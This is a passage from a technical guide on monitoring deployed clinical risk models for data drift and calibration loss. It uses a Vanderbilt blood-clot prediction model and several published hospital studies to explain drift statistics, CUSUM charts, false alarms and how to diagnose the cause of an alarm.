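This test would catch the unit error from the earlier section on tracing inputs, where a hospital divides C-reactive protein by ten. A quarter of the original results were below 10.2. After the error, three-quarters would be below 11.6, so D would be nearly 0.5. In the later Vanderbilt data, about 530 patients a month had C-reactive protein measured. With that many, a D above about 0.07 would be significant at the 1% level. The team should leave filled values out of the test and chart them separately, because the many patients assigned the median would otherwise hide the error.

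Some shifts are temporary. In *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023), lactate and albumin, a blood protein, differed significantly from the training data on the same test in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. By 2023 the difference was no longer significant.

Testing inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they occur together, so Williams and colleagues also trained a second model to tell visits in 2016–2017 from later ones. Its AUROC was 0.701, so it could partly distinguish the two periods.

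### The distribution of scores

The team can apply the same statistics to the model's scores. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the rule for an alarm as:

δ(scores now, scores in the reference period) > ε

δ is any measure of difference, such as the PSI or D, and ε is a limit the team sets in advance. For VTE-AI, the simplest version is a weekly chart of the share of patients above 3.6%. Ward doctors would also notice a change in that share, because it determines the number of prompts.

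A score weights its inputs, so a change in an unimportant input barely moves the distribution of scores. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If trauma admissions rise while a fault leaves some central lines out of the data, the average score may stay the same even though the patients with those lines score too low. The team therefore also needs charts of the main inputs.

These checks will all miss an isolated bad value. Guan and colleagues point out that one extreme laboratory result can produce a confident but wrong prediction even when the overall distribution is normal. The software should check each value against a plausible range before it calculates the score.

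### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care organization, caught a change in one of its laboratory tests this way. Its model estimates the probability that an outpatient will be hospitalized within a year. Nurses use the estimates to decide which people with chronic illnesses to contact first, at intervals of six months to two years. The gradient-boosting model has 48 inputs, including diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values. Clalit trained it in 2020 on data from 2018 and tested it on data from 2019.

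One input is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new LDH test kit. In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a change in this input's distribution, and an investigation traced it to the kit.

Outcomes would have taken much longer. The full results for patients scored in March 2023 were not available until March 2024.

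The distribution kept moving for 18 months after the switch, probably because the model uses each patient's latest result, which changed only when the patient had a new test. A team that compared each month with the month before might have missed such a gradual change. Comparing each month with the training period avoids this problem.

To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. By the end, nearly 10% of patients had risk scores off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% had scores off by more than 1 percentage point.

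The errors were small, at 0.1 points or less for most patients, and Noori and colleagues don't report that anyone missed a nurse's call because of them. They note that a change in a more important input could have had a larger effect. The case shows that monitoring can find a real laboratory change within months, but not that it prevented harm. If each input had had an owner, as in the inventory, the team could have known about the change in March.

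### Shifts in scores at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried to identify the harmful changes without waiting for outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 general medical patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model, a neural network with 91 inputs, predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

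They trained the model on a reference group and ran it on both that group and new patients. They then compared the two sets of outputs with a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If nothing has changed, new patients' outputs are as similar to old patients' outputs as old patients' outputs are to each other, and the result is close to zero. The team chose this combination because it worked best on artificial faults, such as random noise and swapped inputs. They repeated the test each day on the latest 14 days of data to follow changes over time.

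Because the method compares outputs, it mostly ignores changes that don't affect the model. In 2015 two of the hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, and the method found no shift. It did find shifts at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of clotting. When the team later checked the outcomes, the AUROC had fallen by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease and, after the BNP change, by 0.26 among those with diseases of the nervous system.

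Whether the researchers detected a shift also depended on the length of the period they examined. They found none when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but using a 14-day window, they found one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

The method still can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones without outcomes, which the team needed to confirm the loss of accuracy. The study also tested too few kinds of change to estimate how often such an alarm is false. The researchers filled some gaps in the data with later results from the same patient, which a live model wouldn't have. They also report that retraining after detected shifts raised the AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. That gain is hard to believe, because it would mean the unchanged model's AUROC was at most 0.56.

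The method also needs many patients. The best setting for triggering retraining used 1,000 admissions per test. Vanderbilt's main hospital has that many in about nine days, but a hospital with 300 admissions a month would need more than three months.

### Whether input shifts predict a loss of accuracy

Input monitoring would be more useful if a shift in the inputs reliably predicted a loss of accuracy. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025), Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues looked for this link in 239,246 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the public database from Beth Israel Deaconess. They grouped the years 2008 to 2019 by how similar the patients' data were. Separately, they trained a model on each year's data to predict death in hospital, tested it on every other year, and grouped the years by the models' performance.

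Both methods split the years into two groups at about 2014, and the match between them was statistically significant for nearly all performance measures. The researchers attribute the split mainly to the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. The switch happened in 2015, but the database gives dates only approximately, so the assigned years can be off by one.

This is weak evidence that input shifts can give an early warning. The analysis has only 12 yearly points and one major break, and it never used a shift in one year to forecast a loss of accuracy in the next. It shows that a change as large as a new coding system affects both the inputs and the performance, as Yang and colleagues had already found in the same hospital's data, but not what to expect from a smaller change, such as the rise in missing sodium values.

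*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalization and death. Between 2016 and 2021, the model identified a smaller share of high-risk patients and produced more false alarms. The largest changes came during the pandemic, when the mix of patients and the use of laboratory tests also shifted.

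A tool for deciding which patients need blood cultures showed no loss of accuracy during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, the tool's patients from October 2021 to September 2022 included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data, and the hospital changed its COVID-19 rules every month from early 2022. The AUROC stayed at 0.78, and none of the accuracy measures crossed its control limits.

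A model's accuracy can also change while its inputs look normal, if patients with the same data come to have a different risk. In *Assessing the effects of data drift*, Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2023) conclude from their work on sepsis models that monitoring input distributions alone is not enough. Noori and colleagues kept a log of a model in New York that predicts whether outpatients will miss their appointments. During severe weather, more patients stayed away and the AUROC fell by up to 0.084. They found this only after linking the log to both attendance records and the National Weather Service archive.

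### False alarms

A common objection to input monitoring is that most changes are harmless, so the team will learn to ignore the alarms. Monitoring many inputs also produces false alarms by chance. VTE-AI has 22 inputs if type of admission counts as one, and five of them are measurements that also need a chart of missing values, which makes 27 charts. With limits of three standard errors, chance alone produces about one false alarm every 14 months if the charts are monthly, and about one every two weeks if they are daily. Real but harmless changes cause further alarms.

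The study by Williams and colleagues supports both sides of the argument. Their model predicts at triage whether an emergency patient at a hospital in Perth, Australia, will be admitted. They trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The PSI for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters. Yet the average AUROC was slightly higher than in training (0.875 compared with 0.860), so a team that looked only at ranking would have dismissed the high PSI values as false alarms.

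But the model's average calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.047. The hospital would use the predictions to plan beds, and the average error in the daily number of beds rose from almost zero to 7.4.

The alarm would still have been little help in deciding when to act, because it would have been on in nearly every quarter from 2018, whereas performance got worse mainly between 2020 and 2022. Once the team has investigated and accepted a change, it should also compare new data with the most recent accepted period, so that only a further change triggers a new alarm. It should keep the comparison with the training data to catch slow changes like the one at Clalit, but review it less often.

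### Rank the inputs by their effect on the score

The team can also reduce false alarms by giving priority to changes that matter to the model. In a logistic regression, this takes one line of arithmetic:

change in the average log-odds = Σ b × (change in the average of x)

Each b is the model's weight for an input x. With the odds ratios and patient counts published by Tillman and colleagues, some of the changes between the two Vanderbilt periods compare as follows:

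| Change | Size in standard errors, one month | Change in average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma admissions, 1.9% to 7.5% | 24 | 0.052 |
| No sodium result, 16.2% to 21.0% | 7.8 | About 0.003 |
| Fluid or electrolyte disorder, 36.5% to 39.0% | 3.2 | 0.023 |
| Cardiac arrhythmia, 37.7% to 39.3% | 2.0 | 0.017 |
| Central line, 2.9% to 3.4% | 1.6 | 0.005 |

The sodium figure assumes that the additional patients without a result had a true average of 135, three units below the median. Even under that assumption, the sodium change has the smallest effect on the scores, although it is the second largest in standard errors. The change in arrhythmias has more than five times that effect but would not trigger a three-standard-error alarm.

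A change in the inputs can shift the scores a lot without making them wrong. If more trauma patients really are arriving, the average score should rise, because trauma patients are more likely to develop clots. The team should first find out whether the patients changed or only the data did.

Faults that affect few patients also barely change the average. If half of the central lines were missing from the records, the average log-odds would fall by only 0.017, about as much as it rose with the change in arrhythmias, but some patients with an unrecorded line would lose their prompt. The team should also rerun the model on logged inputs, once as recorded and once with the suspected fault, and count the patients whose predicted risk crosses 3.6% between the two runs. Clalit used a similar comparison to measure the effect of its new kit.

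No one seems to have published a count of how many false alarms such a ranking prevents. The Toronto results fit the idea, since the method that compared the model's outputs didn't flag the new troponin test. But the ranking wouldn't have stopped the constant alarm in Perth, because the input that set it off, the patient's main complaint, was the third most important in that model.

For VTE-AI, a sensible start would be daily checks of the number of scores and weekly charts of central lines, admission type, the main diagnosis groups and the share of patients above the threshold. A sudden fall in recorded central lines would justify calling the ward the same day. The team can review the sodium and chloride charts monthly. Those two results and urea nitrogen usually come from the same blood sample, so the team should treat simultaneous alarms for them as one event.

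## Watch the outcomes for loss of accuracy

To check whether VTE-AI's predictions are still accurate, the team must count the clots that develop in hospital. Vanderbilt finds them through the diagnosis codes of discharged patients. Tillman and colleagues checked 120 of the coded cases against the patients' scans, and the codes were right every time. This suggests that false codes are rare, probably below 3%, but the check can't find clots that the coders missed. A hospital that starts to scan more patients' legs will also record more clots, even if the true risk stays the same. The team should decide how to count clots before it starts a monitoring chart, and review some patient records again whenever the count changes.

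### What each statistic detects

The simplest statistic to follow is the monthly observed-to-expected ratio, where the expected number is the sum of the patients' predicted probabilities. For EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, this ratio roughly halved between 2001 and 2011. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland over that period. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. At the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37.

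A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10% and another 1,000 patients a risk of 1%, so it expects 20 events. If the true risks are 5% and 1.5%, 20 events occur and the ratio is perfect, although the model has doubled the risk of one group and understated that of the other. The calibration slope, b in this equation, catches such errors:

log-odds of the actual risk = a + b × (predicted log-odds)

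In the example, b is about 0.5, so the predictions are too extreme. To find the calibration intercept, statisticians usually fix b at 1 and estimate only a. The actual odds are then e^a times the predicted odds, so the intercept detects the same overall error as the ratio.

A model can rank patients well even when its observed-to-expected ratio and calibration slope are both poor. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that had an AUROC near 0.90 on patients from a new area, but an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.613 and a slope of 0.304. With that slope, if the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the actual odds are only about twice as high.

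The two numbers also point to different repairs. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses a registry of Silesian intensive-care units from 2010 to 2020, separates level drift from structural drift. In level drift, all risks move together and a new intercept corrects the model, while structural drift requires new weights for the inputs. After adjustment for the other factors, 15 of 37 associations between a patient factor and death changed significantly between the earlier and later years. Yet the slope of the whole model stayed near 1 and only the intercept moved, because many of the changes offset each other. *Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* found a similar pattern in its logistic regression after the death rate fell.

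The table adds two methods for following these statistics over time, which come up again below:

| Statistic or method | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Patients in the wrong order of risk | Risks that are all too high or all too low |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, calibration intercept | Risks too high or too low overall | Errors that cancel out between groups |
| Calibration slope | Risks too extreme or too similar | An error that affects every patient equally |
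| Cumulative-sum chart | A small change that lasts | A brief change that soon reverses |
| Adaptive window | A change and roughly when it began | A change that affects few events |

### Drift in American veterans' hospitals

Two studies followed models for most of a decade. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models on 2003 admissions to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on the next nine years. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, did the same for death within 30 days of admission. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt thesis, compares the results:

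| | Kidney injury acquired in hospital | Death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2003 | 2006 |
| Test data | 2004–2012 | 2007–2013 |
| AUROC | Stable, about 0.75 | Stable |
| Calibration | All seven models increasingly overestimated risk | All seven models increasingly overestimated risk |
| Models that drifted less | Random forest, neural network | Random forest, neural network, L2-penalized regression |
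| Change that explains the difference between models | Links between inputs and outcome | Mix of patients |

The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If a model's average prediction matched the observed rate in 2003 and then stayed the same, its observed-to-expected ratio would have dropped to 0.81. The patients also became older, and more of them had cancer or diabetes, which probably raised the predictions and pushed the ratio even lower.

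An L2 penalty, which shrinks a regression's weights towards zero, seems to have protected the mortality model from drift. VTE-AI resembles the models that drifted more, because Tillman and colleagues used a penalty to choose its inputs but then refitted the weights without one.

Regression wasn't the weaker choice in every study. In a readmission study that *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* reviews, logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while random forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Both findings may be right, because the slope doesn't detect a general overestimate of risk, which was the main fault in the veterans' hospitals. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, with more than 220,000 patients, found some calibration drift in every type of model. Hospitals therefore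 need to check their models whichever algorithm they use.

Drift also comes in bursts. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of outcomes after surgery from 2014 to 2023 and recalibrated each one only when monitoring showed that it had drifted. The mortality model needed recalibrating twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The pneumonia and readmission models each needed it twice in 2020, so an annual check would have been too slow that year and unnecessary in most others. Davis and colleagues likewise advise hospitals to respond to periods of rapid drift rather than rely on a fixed yearly date.

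### Three models at two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) is more reassuring. It tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre, with about 370,000 cases in total. It trained the models on data up to 2017 or 2018 and tested them on each later year up to 2021. No AUROC differed significantly between years, even during the pandemic. For kidney injury at the community hospital, for example, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021.

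Calibration of the German models shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury, which the study defined by standard clinical criteria instead of discharge codes. Calibration for kidney injury did shift at the veterans' hospitals, but those models had nine test years in which to drift, and the German models had only three or four.

The study concludes that the shifts had no effect on the models' clinical usefulness, which it measured by net benefit:

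net benefit = (true alarms / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the alert threshold. At a 2% threshold, the regression that Ko and colleagues tested at Vanderbilt has a net benefit of about 0.0076, equivalent to finding 7.6 clots per 1,000 admissions with no false alarms. The formula includes only patients above the threshold, so net benefit hardly changes if a calibration shift moves few patients across it.

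This result is reassuring for a hospital that uses its scores only to trigger alerts, but less so for one that shows doctors the percentage. Delirium and sepsis each affected only about 1% to 2% of patients, so a moderate loss of accuracy could have gone undetected. The corresponding author works for Dedalus HealthCare, a software company, and the researchers evaluated models they had developed themselves.

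### How long a hospital must wait

VTE-AI's clot rate rose from 9.0 per 1,000 admissions in 2018–2020 to 13.8 in the following 18 months. Suppose the whole rise happened overnight and the team was comparing clots with the old rate. Vanderbilt's data contain 3,475 admissions a month:

expected clots = 3,475 × 0.00897 = 31.2

observed clots = 48.0

standard deviation = √31.2 = 5.6

excess = (48.0 − 31.2) / 5.6 = 3.0 standard deviations

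An average month would just reach the usual three-standard-deviation limit. About half of all months would fall short of it by chance, so the alarm might take two or three months to go off.

A hospital with 200 admissions a month expects 1.8 clots and now gets 2.8, which nobody would notice. The excess grows in proportion to the number of months, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root:

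months needed = (3 × 1.34 / 0.97)² = 17.2

The alarm would come in the eighteenth month, when the hospital had recorded about 50 clots and expected 32.

Even this is optimistic, because a higher clot rate isn't an error if the model predicted it. Vanderbilt was admitting more trauma patients, and their scores were higher. The average gap between predicted and actual risk in the later data was 0.003, so VTE-AI's average prediction must have been at least about 10.8 per 1,000. If the model was underestimating risk throughout, the observed-to-expected ratio was 13.8/10.8, or 1.28. The intercept and slope of Ko and colleagues' regression imply a similar figure. A ratio of 1.28 is a smaller signal than the rise in the raw clot rate, so it takes longer to detect:

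| Hospitals | Raw clot rate rises from 9.0 to 13.8 | Ratio rises from 1 to 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, 3,475 admissions a month | 1 month | 3 months |
| One hospital with 200 | 18 months | 4½ years |
| Three such hospitals pooled, all affected | 6 months | 18 months |
| Three pooled, only one affected | More than 4 years | 13 years |

Pooling the hospitals' data helps a great deal if all the hospitals share the cause, such as a new coding rule. If the fault is in one hospital, data from the other two dilute it, and the pooled chart shows it later than that hospital's own chart. The team should therefore keep both the pooled chart and a separate chart for each hospital.

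A longer window needs no partners, but the hospital keeps using the faulty scores while it waits. It could also lower the threshold for investigating to two standard deviations, which shortens the wait in the small hospital from 18 months to 8. About one check in 44 would then raise a false alarm by chance, which is tolerable if the hospital responds by reading some charts rather than switching off the model.

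### Cumulative-sum charts

A monthly chart forgets each month as soon as the next begins. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart carries the excess forward:

new sum = old sum + observed − expected − allowance

If the result is negative, the sum goes back to zero. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and a common choice is half a standard deviation, with an alarm at five. In this invented example, the model expects 38 clots a month, the allowance is 3 and the alarm limit is 31. From month 4 the true rate is about 1.28 times the prediction:

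| Month | Observed clots | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 42 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 34 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | 47 | +6 | 6 |
| 5 | 53 | +12 | 18 |
| 6 | 46 | +5 | 23 |
| 7 | 50 | +9 | 32: alarm |

No single month reaches the 57 clots needed for an alarm on a monthly chart, but the CUSUM chart gives an alarm in the fourth month of the change. Its sum detects only excess clots, so the team needs a second sum, with the signs reversed, to detect when the model begins to overestimate risk.

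### BEACON's accuracy gap between women and men

A CUSUM chart can track any statistic, including the difference in accuracy between two groups. Noori and colleagues used one for BEACON, the intensive-care model in Bern. Its AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men. They calculated the gap for consecutive 18-day periods and set a warning line at a cumulative sum of 0.225, or four standard deviations.

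In early February 2026 the gap reached 0.311, and the sum rose to 0.231, just over the threshold. The sum soon fell again. Noori and colleagues think that small numbers of patients caused the spike, and the patient counts support this explanation. The log covers 64 women in 114 days, or about ten in each period, so one or two unusual patients could change the AUROC a lot.

The smaller gap over the whole pilot deserves more attention than the alarm because it is based on all the patients, and a chart that looks for changes may miss a difference that was there from the start. Such a chart may also miss a lasting difference between age groups. BEACON's AUROC for respiratory failure was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 or over, though older patients may be harder to rank. A hospital that charts subgroups should define each period by a minimum number of events, not by days,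 and report the overall difference next to the chart.

### Adaptive windows

The team also has to decide how much past data to include. A short window of recent patients reveals a change quickly but contains few events, while a long one mixes patients from before and after the change. With an adaptive window, the software adjusts the length automatically. It stores each recent patient's error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk. After each new batch, it tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part.

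As long as nothing changes, the window keeps growing and the method can detect smaller errors. After an alarm, the split gives an approximate start date for the error, which the team can compare with the dates of new laboratory kits or software updates. The team can also recalibrate the model on the patients in the newer part. But the method needs as many clots as any other. At 200 admissions a month, the window would have to grow for years before the method could detect a ratio of 1.28.

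### Few outcomes and repeated checks

For some conditions a doctor must read the chart to establish the outcome, so the hospital knows it for only a few patients. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine those few with automatic labels for everyone else. In its simplest form, their estimate applied to a clot rate is:

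estimated rate = rate according to the program, in unreviewed patients + average of (doctor's label − program's label), in reviewed patients

The second term corrects the program's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the program is poor. Suppose a program uses scan reports to label which of a month's 3,475 admissions had a clot, and it disagrees with doctors on 2 patients in 1,000. If doctors also review 200 charts at random, the standard error of the estimated clot rate would be about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.8 from the 200 charts alone. Without the program, doctors would have to read more than 900 charts to match that.

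If the hospital had the true outcome for all 3,475 patients, the standard error would be 0.2 points. The method can therefore compensate for missing outcomes but not for rare ones, and Vanderbilt, which has a code for every discharge, would mainly gain speed. VTE-AI also can't serve as the labelling program, because the method gives each patient the more likely label. Almost nobody's risk of a clot exceeds 50%, so VTE-AI would label nearly every patient "no clot". Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images, language models and telecommunications, not on hospital data.

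Their method also deals with repeated checks. If a team runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month for two years, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a lower limit for the model's average error that holds at every check at once. The alarm sounds only when this limit exceeds the upper limit for the original error plus a tolerance. The team can check the model as often as it likes, and the chance of any false alarm stays below a level the team chose in advance.

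This protection makes the test less sensitive. In the simplest version, which the paper takes from earlier work, the margin on the original error is √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of patients and δ is the accepted chance of error. With the 62,546 later Vanderbilt admissions and a δ of 2.5%, the margin is 0.54 percentage points, more than a third of the clot rate. The new method uses a tighter margin, but it averages the error over the whole time since launch. If a model fails after two good years, the average six months later reflects only a fifth of the increase in error.

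Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should treat all monitoring as formal statistical testing with known error rates. For a hospital that runs many monitoring charts, they suggest procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false. They also want the team to decide in advance the smallest loss of accuracy that matters to patients, so that a large hospital doesn't react to a trivial one. Their paper is a proposal, and it lists the shortage of known outcomes as an unsolved problem. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health-care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch.

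A small hospital using VTE-AI would probably do best with two CUSUM charts, one pooled across hospitals and one for its own patients. These charts are easy to explain to the people who have to act on them.

### How treatment hides errors

All these methods assume that the outcome shows whether the prediction was right. Once doctors act on the scores, it may not. Suppose VTE-AI correctly flags 1,000 patients, of whom 43 would develop a clot, and the prompts halve that number, as Vanderbilt hopes:

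| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted clots | 43 | 43 |
| Observed clots | 43 | 22 |
| Apparent false alarms | 957 | 978 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.0 | 0.51 |

The 21 patients whom the drug saved look like false alarms. Recalibrating to match the ratio would roughly halve the predicted odds. The next patient with a true risk of 5% would then score 2.6%, below the 3.6% threshold, and get no prompt for the drug that saved the others.

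Treatment can also hide a real fault. Among patients with prompts:

apparent ratio = true ratio × (1 − share treated because of the prompt × share of their clots prevented)

If the prompts lead doctors to treat 44% of the patients, and treatment prevents half of those patients' clots, the last factor is 0.78. A model with a true ratio of 1.28 would then appear perfectly calibrated.

The size of the effect depends on how often doctors follow the advice. In the children's trial by Walker and colleagues, only 74 of the 974 high-scoring admissions in the intervention group received the drug on a hematologist's recommendation. Even if the drug had always worked, the ratio would have fallen by only about 8%. A more effective alert therefore makes monitoring less reliable. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes the same argument about T-MACS, an emergency-department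 model, but doesn't measure the effect.

Adding heparin to the model's inputs would not easily solve this. Tillman and colleagues point out that doctors give preventive drugs mostly to patients they consider at high risk. A model might therefore learn to associate heparin with more clots and raise the risk score of a patient who is already protected.

### The comparison arm of the VTE-AI trial

Walsh and colleagues will check VTE-AI's accuracy in the trial's standard-care arm, where no prompts alter the outcomes. A computer uses the patient's record number and admission date to assign each eligible admission to prompts or standard care, so the assignment stays the same throughout the stay. Doctors who have seen the prompts may start to treat similar patients in the standard-care arm the same way, but Walsh and colleagues expect this effect to be limited.

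The AUROC in this arm will be lower than 0.89 even if the model works as well as before, because everyone in it scores at least 3.6%. The ratio may also differ from 1 from the start. In past records, 562 of 12,946 comparable admissions (4.3%) had a clot. Ko and colleagues found a rate of 9% among patients above a lower threshold of 2% when they included those already on preventive drugs. Doctors had probably given the drugs to the sicker patients, so the untreated ones had a lower risk than their scores suggested. Vanderbilt should calculate the ratio for the 12,946 past admissions and look for a change from that figure.

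Published accuracy can't serve as a baseline either. AMIA's *Silent Prospective Validation Reveals Performance Gap from Published Model* (2025), a conference abstract from the trial's team, applied the published model to the original study's admissions using data from Epic's Clarity database. The AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.89 on the research data, and retraining raised it to 0.83. A team that expected 0.89 would have mistaken this difference between databases for drift.

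It makes sense not to correct drift during the trial, because recalibrating halfway through would change which patients get prompts. Not diagnosing drift is harder to defend, because if the trial finds no benefit, readers will want to know whether the prompts failed or the scores had become inaccurate. The final calibration check will help, but it averages over the whole year.

The standard-care arm is too small to show more than that. It should have about four clots a month, so a rise in the ratio to 1.28 times its baseline would take about 29 months to detect, but enrolment lasts only 12. Vanderbilt could learn more from the far larger group of patients who also get no prompts because they score below 3.6%. In Ko and colleagues' data, nearly a third of clots, or about 15 a month, occurred in patients who scored below 2%. A CUSUM chart of the larger group wouldn't change anyone's care or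 the trial's design.

Patients below the threshold will matter even more if the trial succeeds. Vanderbilt would then presumably show the prompts for every eligible patient, leaving no comparison arm. It could withhold the prompts from a small random share of patients, but that would be hard to justify once it knew that the prompts prevent clots. Patients below the threshold would then be the main group whose outcomes the prompts don't affect, though their outcomes can't be used to check whether scores above the threshold are still accurate.

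## Find the cause of an alarm and repair or switch off the model

An alarm on an outcome chart means the predictions no longer match what happens to patients, but it doesn't show why. An observed-to-expected ratio of 1.28 can come from a broken data feed, a new laboratory method, sicker patients, less use of heparin or a new way of counting clots. A repair that suits one cause can make another problem worse, so the team should find the cause before changing the model.

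### The order of diagnosis

The team should start with faults in the data, because it can check them within hours and because every later check relies on the same data. The table lists the causes in the order to check them:

| Cause | Typical evidence | Quick check | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken feed | An input vanishes, freezes or drops sharply on one date | Compare the logged inputs of 20 patients with their charts | Repair the feed and leave the model alone |
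| Changed test or code | Values still arrive, but one input jumps while related inputs stay the same | Ask the input's owner; run the same blood samples with both methods | Convert new values to the old scale, or refit |
| Changed patients | Several inputs move together in a way that makes clinical sense | Compare observed and predicted events within each type of patient | Often none; otherwise recalibrate |
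| Changed care | Inputs look normal, but patients with the same score have different outcomes than before | Count treatments, doses and tests ordered | Recalibrate, or refit if only some inputs have changed meaning |
| Changed definition of the outcome | Recorded events jump, but scans and deaths don't follow | Count events by both definitions in the same patients | Keep the old definition, or refit to the new one |

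Reports from clinicians can add to the evidence from charts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give a similar checklist and ask clinicians to report scores that stop making sense to them. Doctors and nurses often know about a new order form or treatment before the team that runs the model does.

The timing of a change helps show whether it came from new codes or new patients. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10. One in six diagnostic categories immediately became over 20% more or less common. Disease rates don't change that fast, so a jump on a single date suggests a change in coding.

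Checking the severity of recorded cases helps to identify a changed definition. The supplement also reports that when Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate among patients with sepsis fell. Coders had probably begun to include milder cases.

Changes in care are harder to detect because the model's inputs may not change at all. The supplement describes a cardiovascular risk model in England that became miscalibrated over the years, most likely because more people took statins. New testing habits can also distort the inputs of a model that treats having a test as a sign of concern about the patient.

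A second model can help find the cause of an alarm. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* reports that when the links between inputs and outcome changed in the veterans' hospitals, the kidney-injury models' errors grew by different amounts. A hospital could run a random forest alongside its regression model without showing the forest's predictions to clinicians. If both models' errors grow by the same amount, a new event rate is a more likely cause than a change in those links.

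### How recalibration hides a broken feed

Suppose Vanderbilt's feed for central lines fails completely. In the later data, 2,120 admissions had a line, and 281 of the 864 clots occurred among them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that VTE-AI was perfectly calibrated before the fault, that all patients with a line have the same risk, and that all patients without one do too. The model now divides the odds of every patient with a line by 3.13:

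| | Clots that occur | Predicted, feed working | Predicted, feed broken | Predicted after recalibration | Predicted once the feed is repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a line | 281 | 281 | 99 | 124 | 345 |
| Other patients | 583 | 583 | 583 | 740 | 740 |
| All patients | 864 | 864 | 682 | 864 | 1,085 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The broken feed produces a ratio of 1.27, almost the same as the 1.28 that gradual drift at Vanderbilt may have produced. If the team raises everyone's odds, the ratio returns to 1.00 and the alarm stops. But the model still predicts fewer than half of the clots in patients with a line, and it now overestimates the risk for everyone else. A patient with a line and a true risk of 8% scores 2.7% while the feed is broken and 3.4% after recalibration, so the doctor gets no prompt in either case.

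If the team recalibrates the model while central lines are missing from the data, the correction stays in place after someone repairs the feed, and the model then predicts about a quarter too many clots. A chart of recorded central lines would have fallen to zero on the day of the failure, so the team should check the input charts before recalibrating.

### What may have changed at Vanderbilt

The rise in clots from 9.0 to 13.8 per 1,000 admissions is a useful case for practising this diagnosis, although the published tables aren't enough to identify the cause.

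Trauma admissions may have increased partly because staff started to register as trauma some patients whom they would previously have registered as emergencies. In Tillman and colleagues' counts, trauma admissions rose from about 69 to 261 a month, while emergency admissions fell from about 1,873 to 1,589. The two categories' combined share of admissions barely changed, from 52.8% to 53.2%. The earlier figure of 69 trauma admissions a month also seems low for the region's top-level trauma center.

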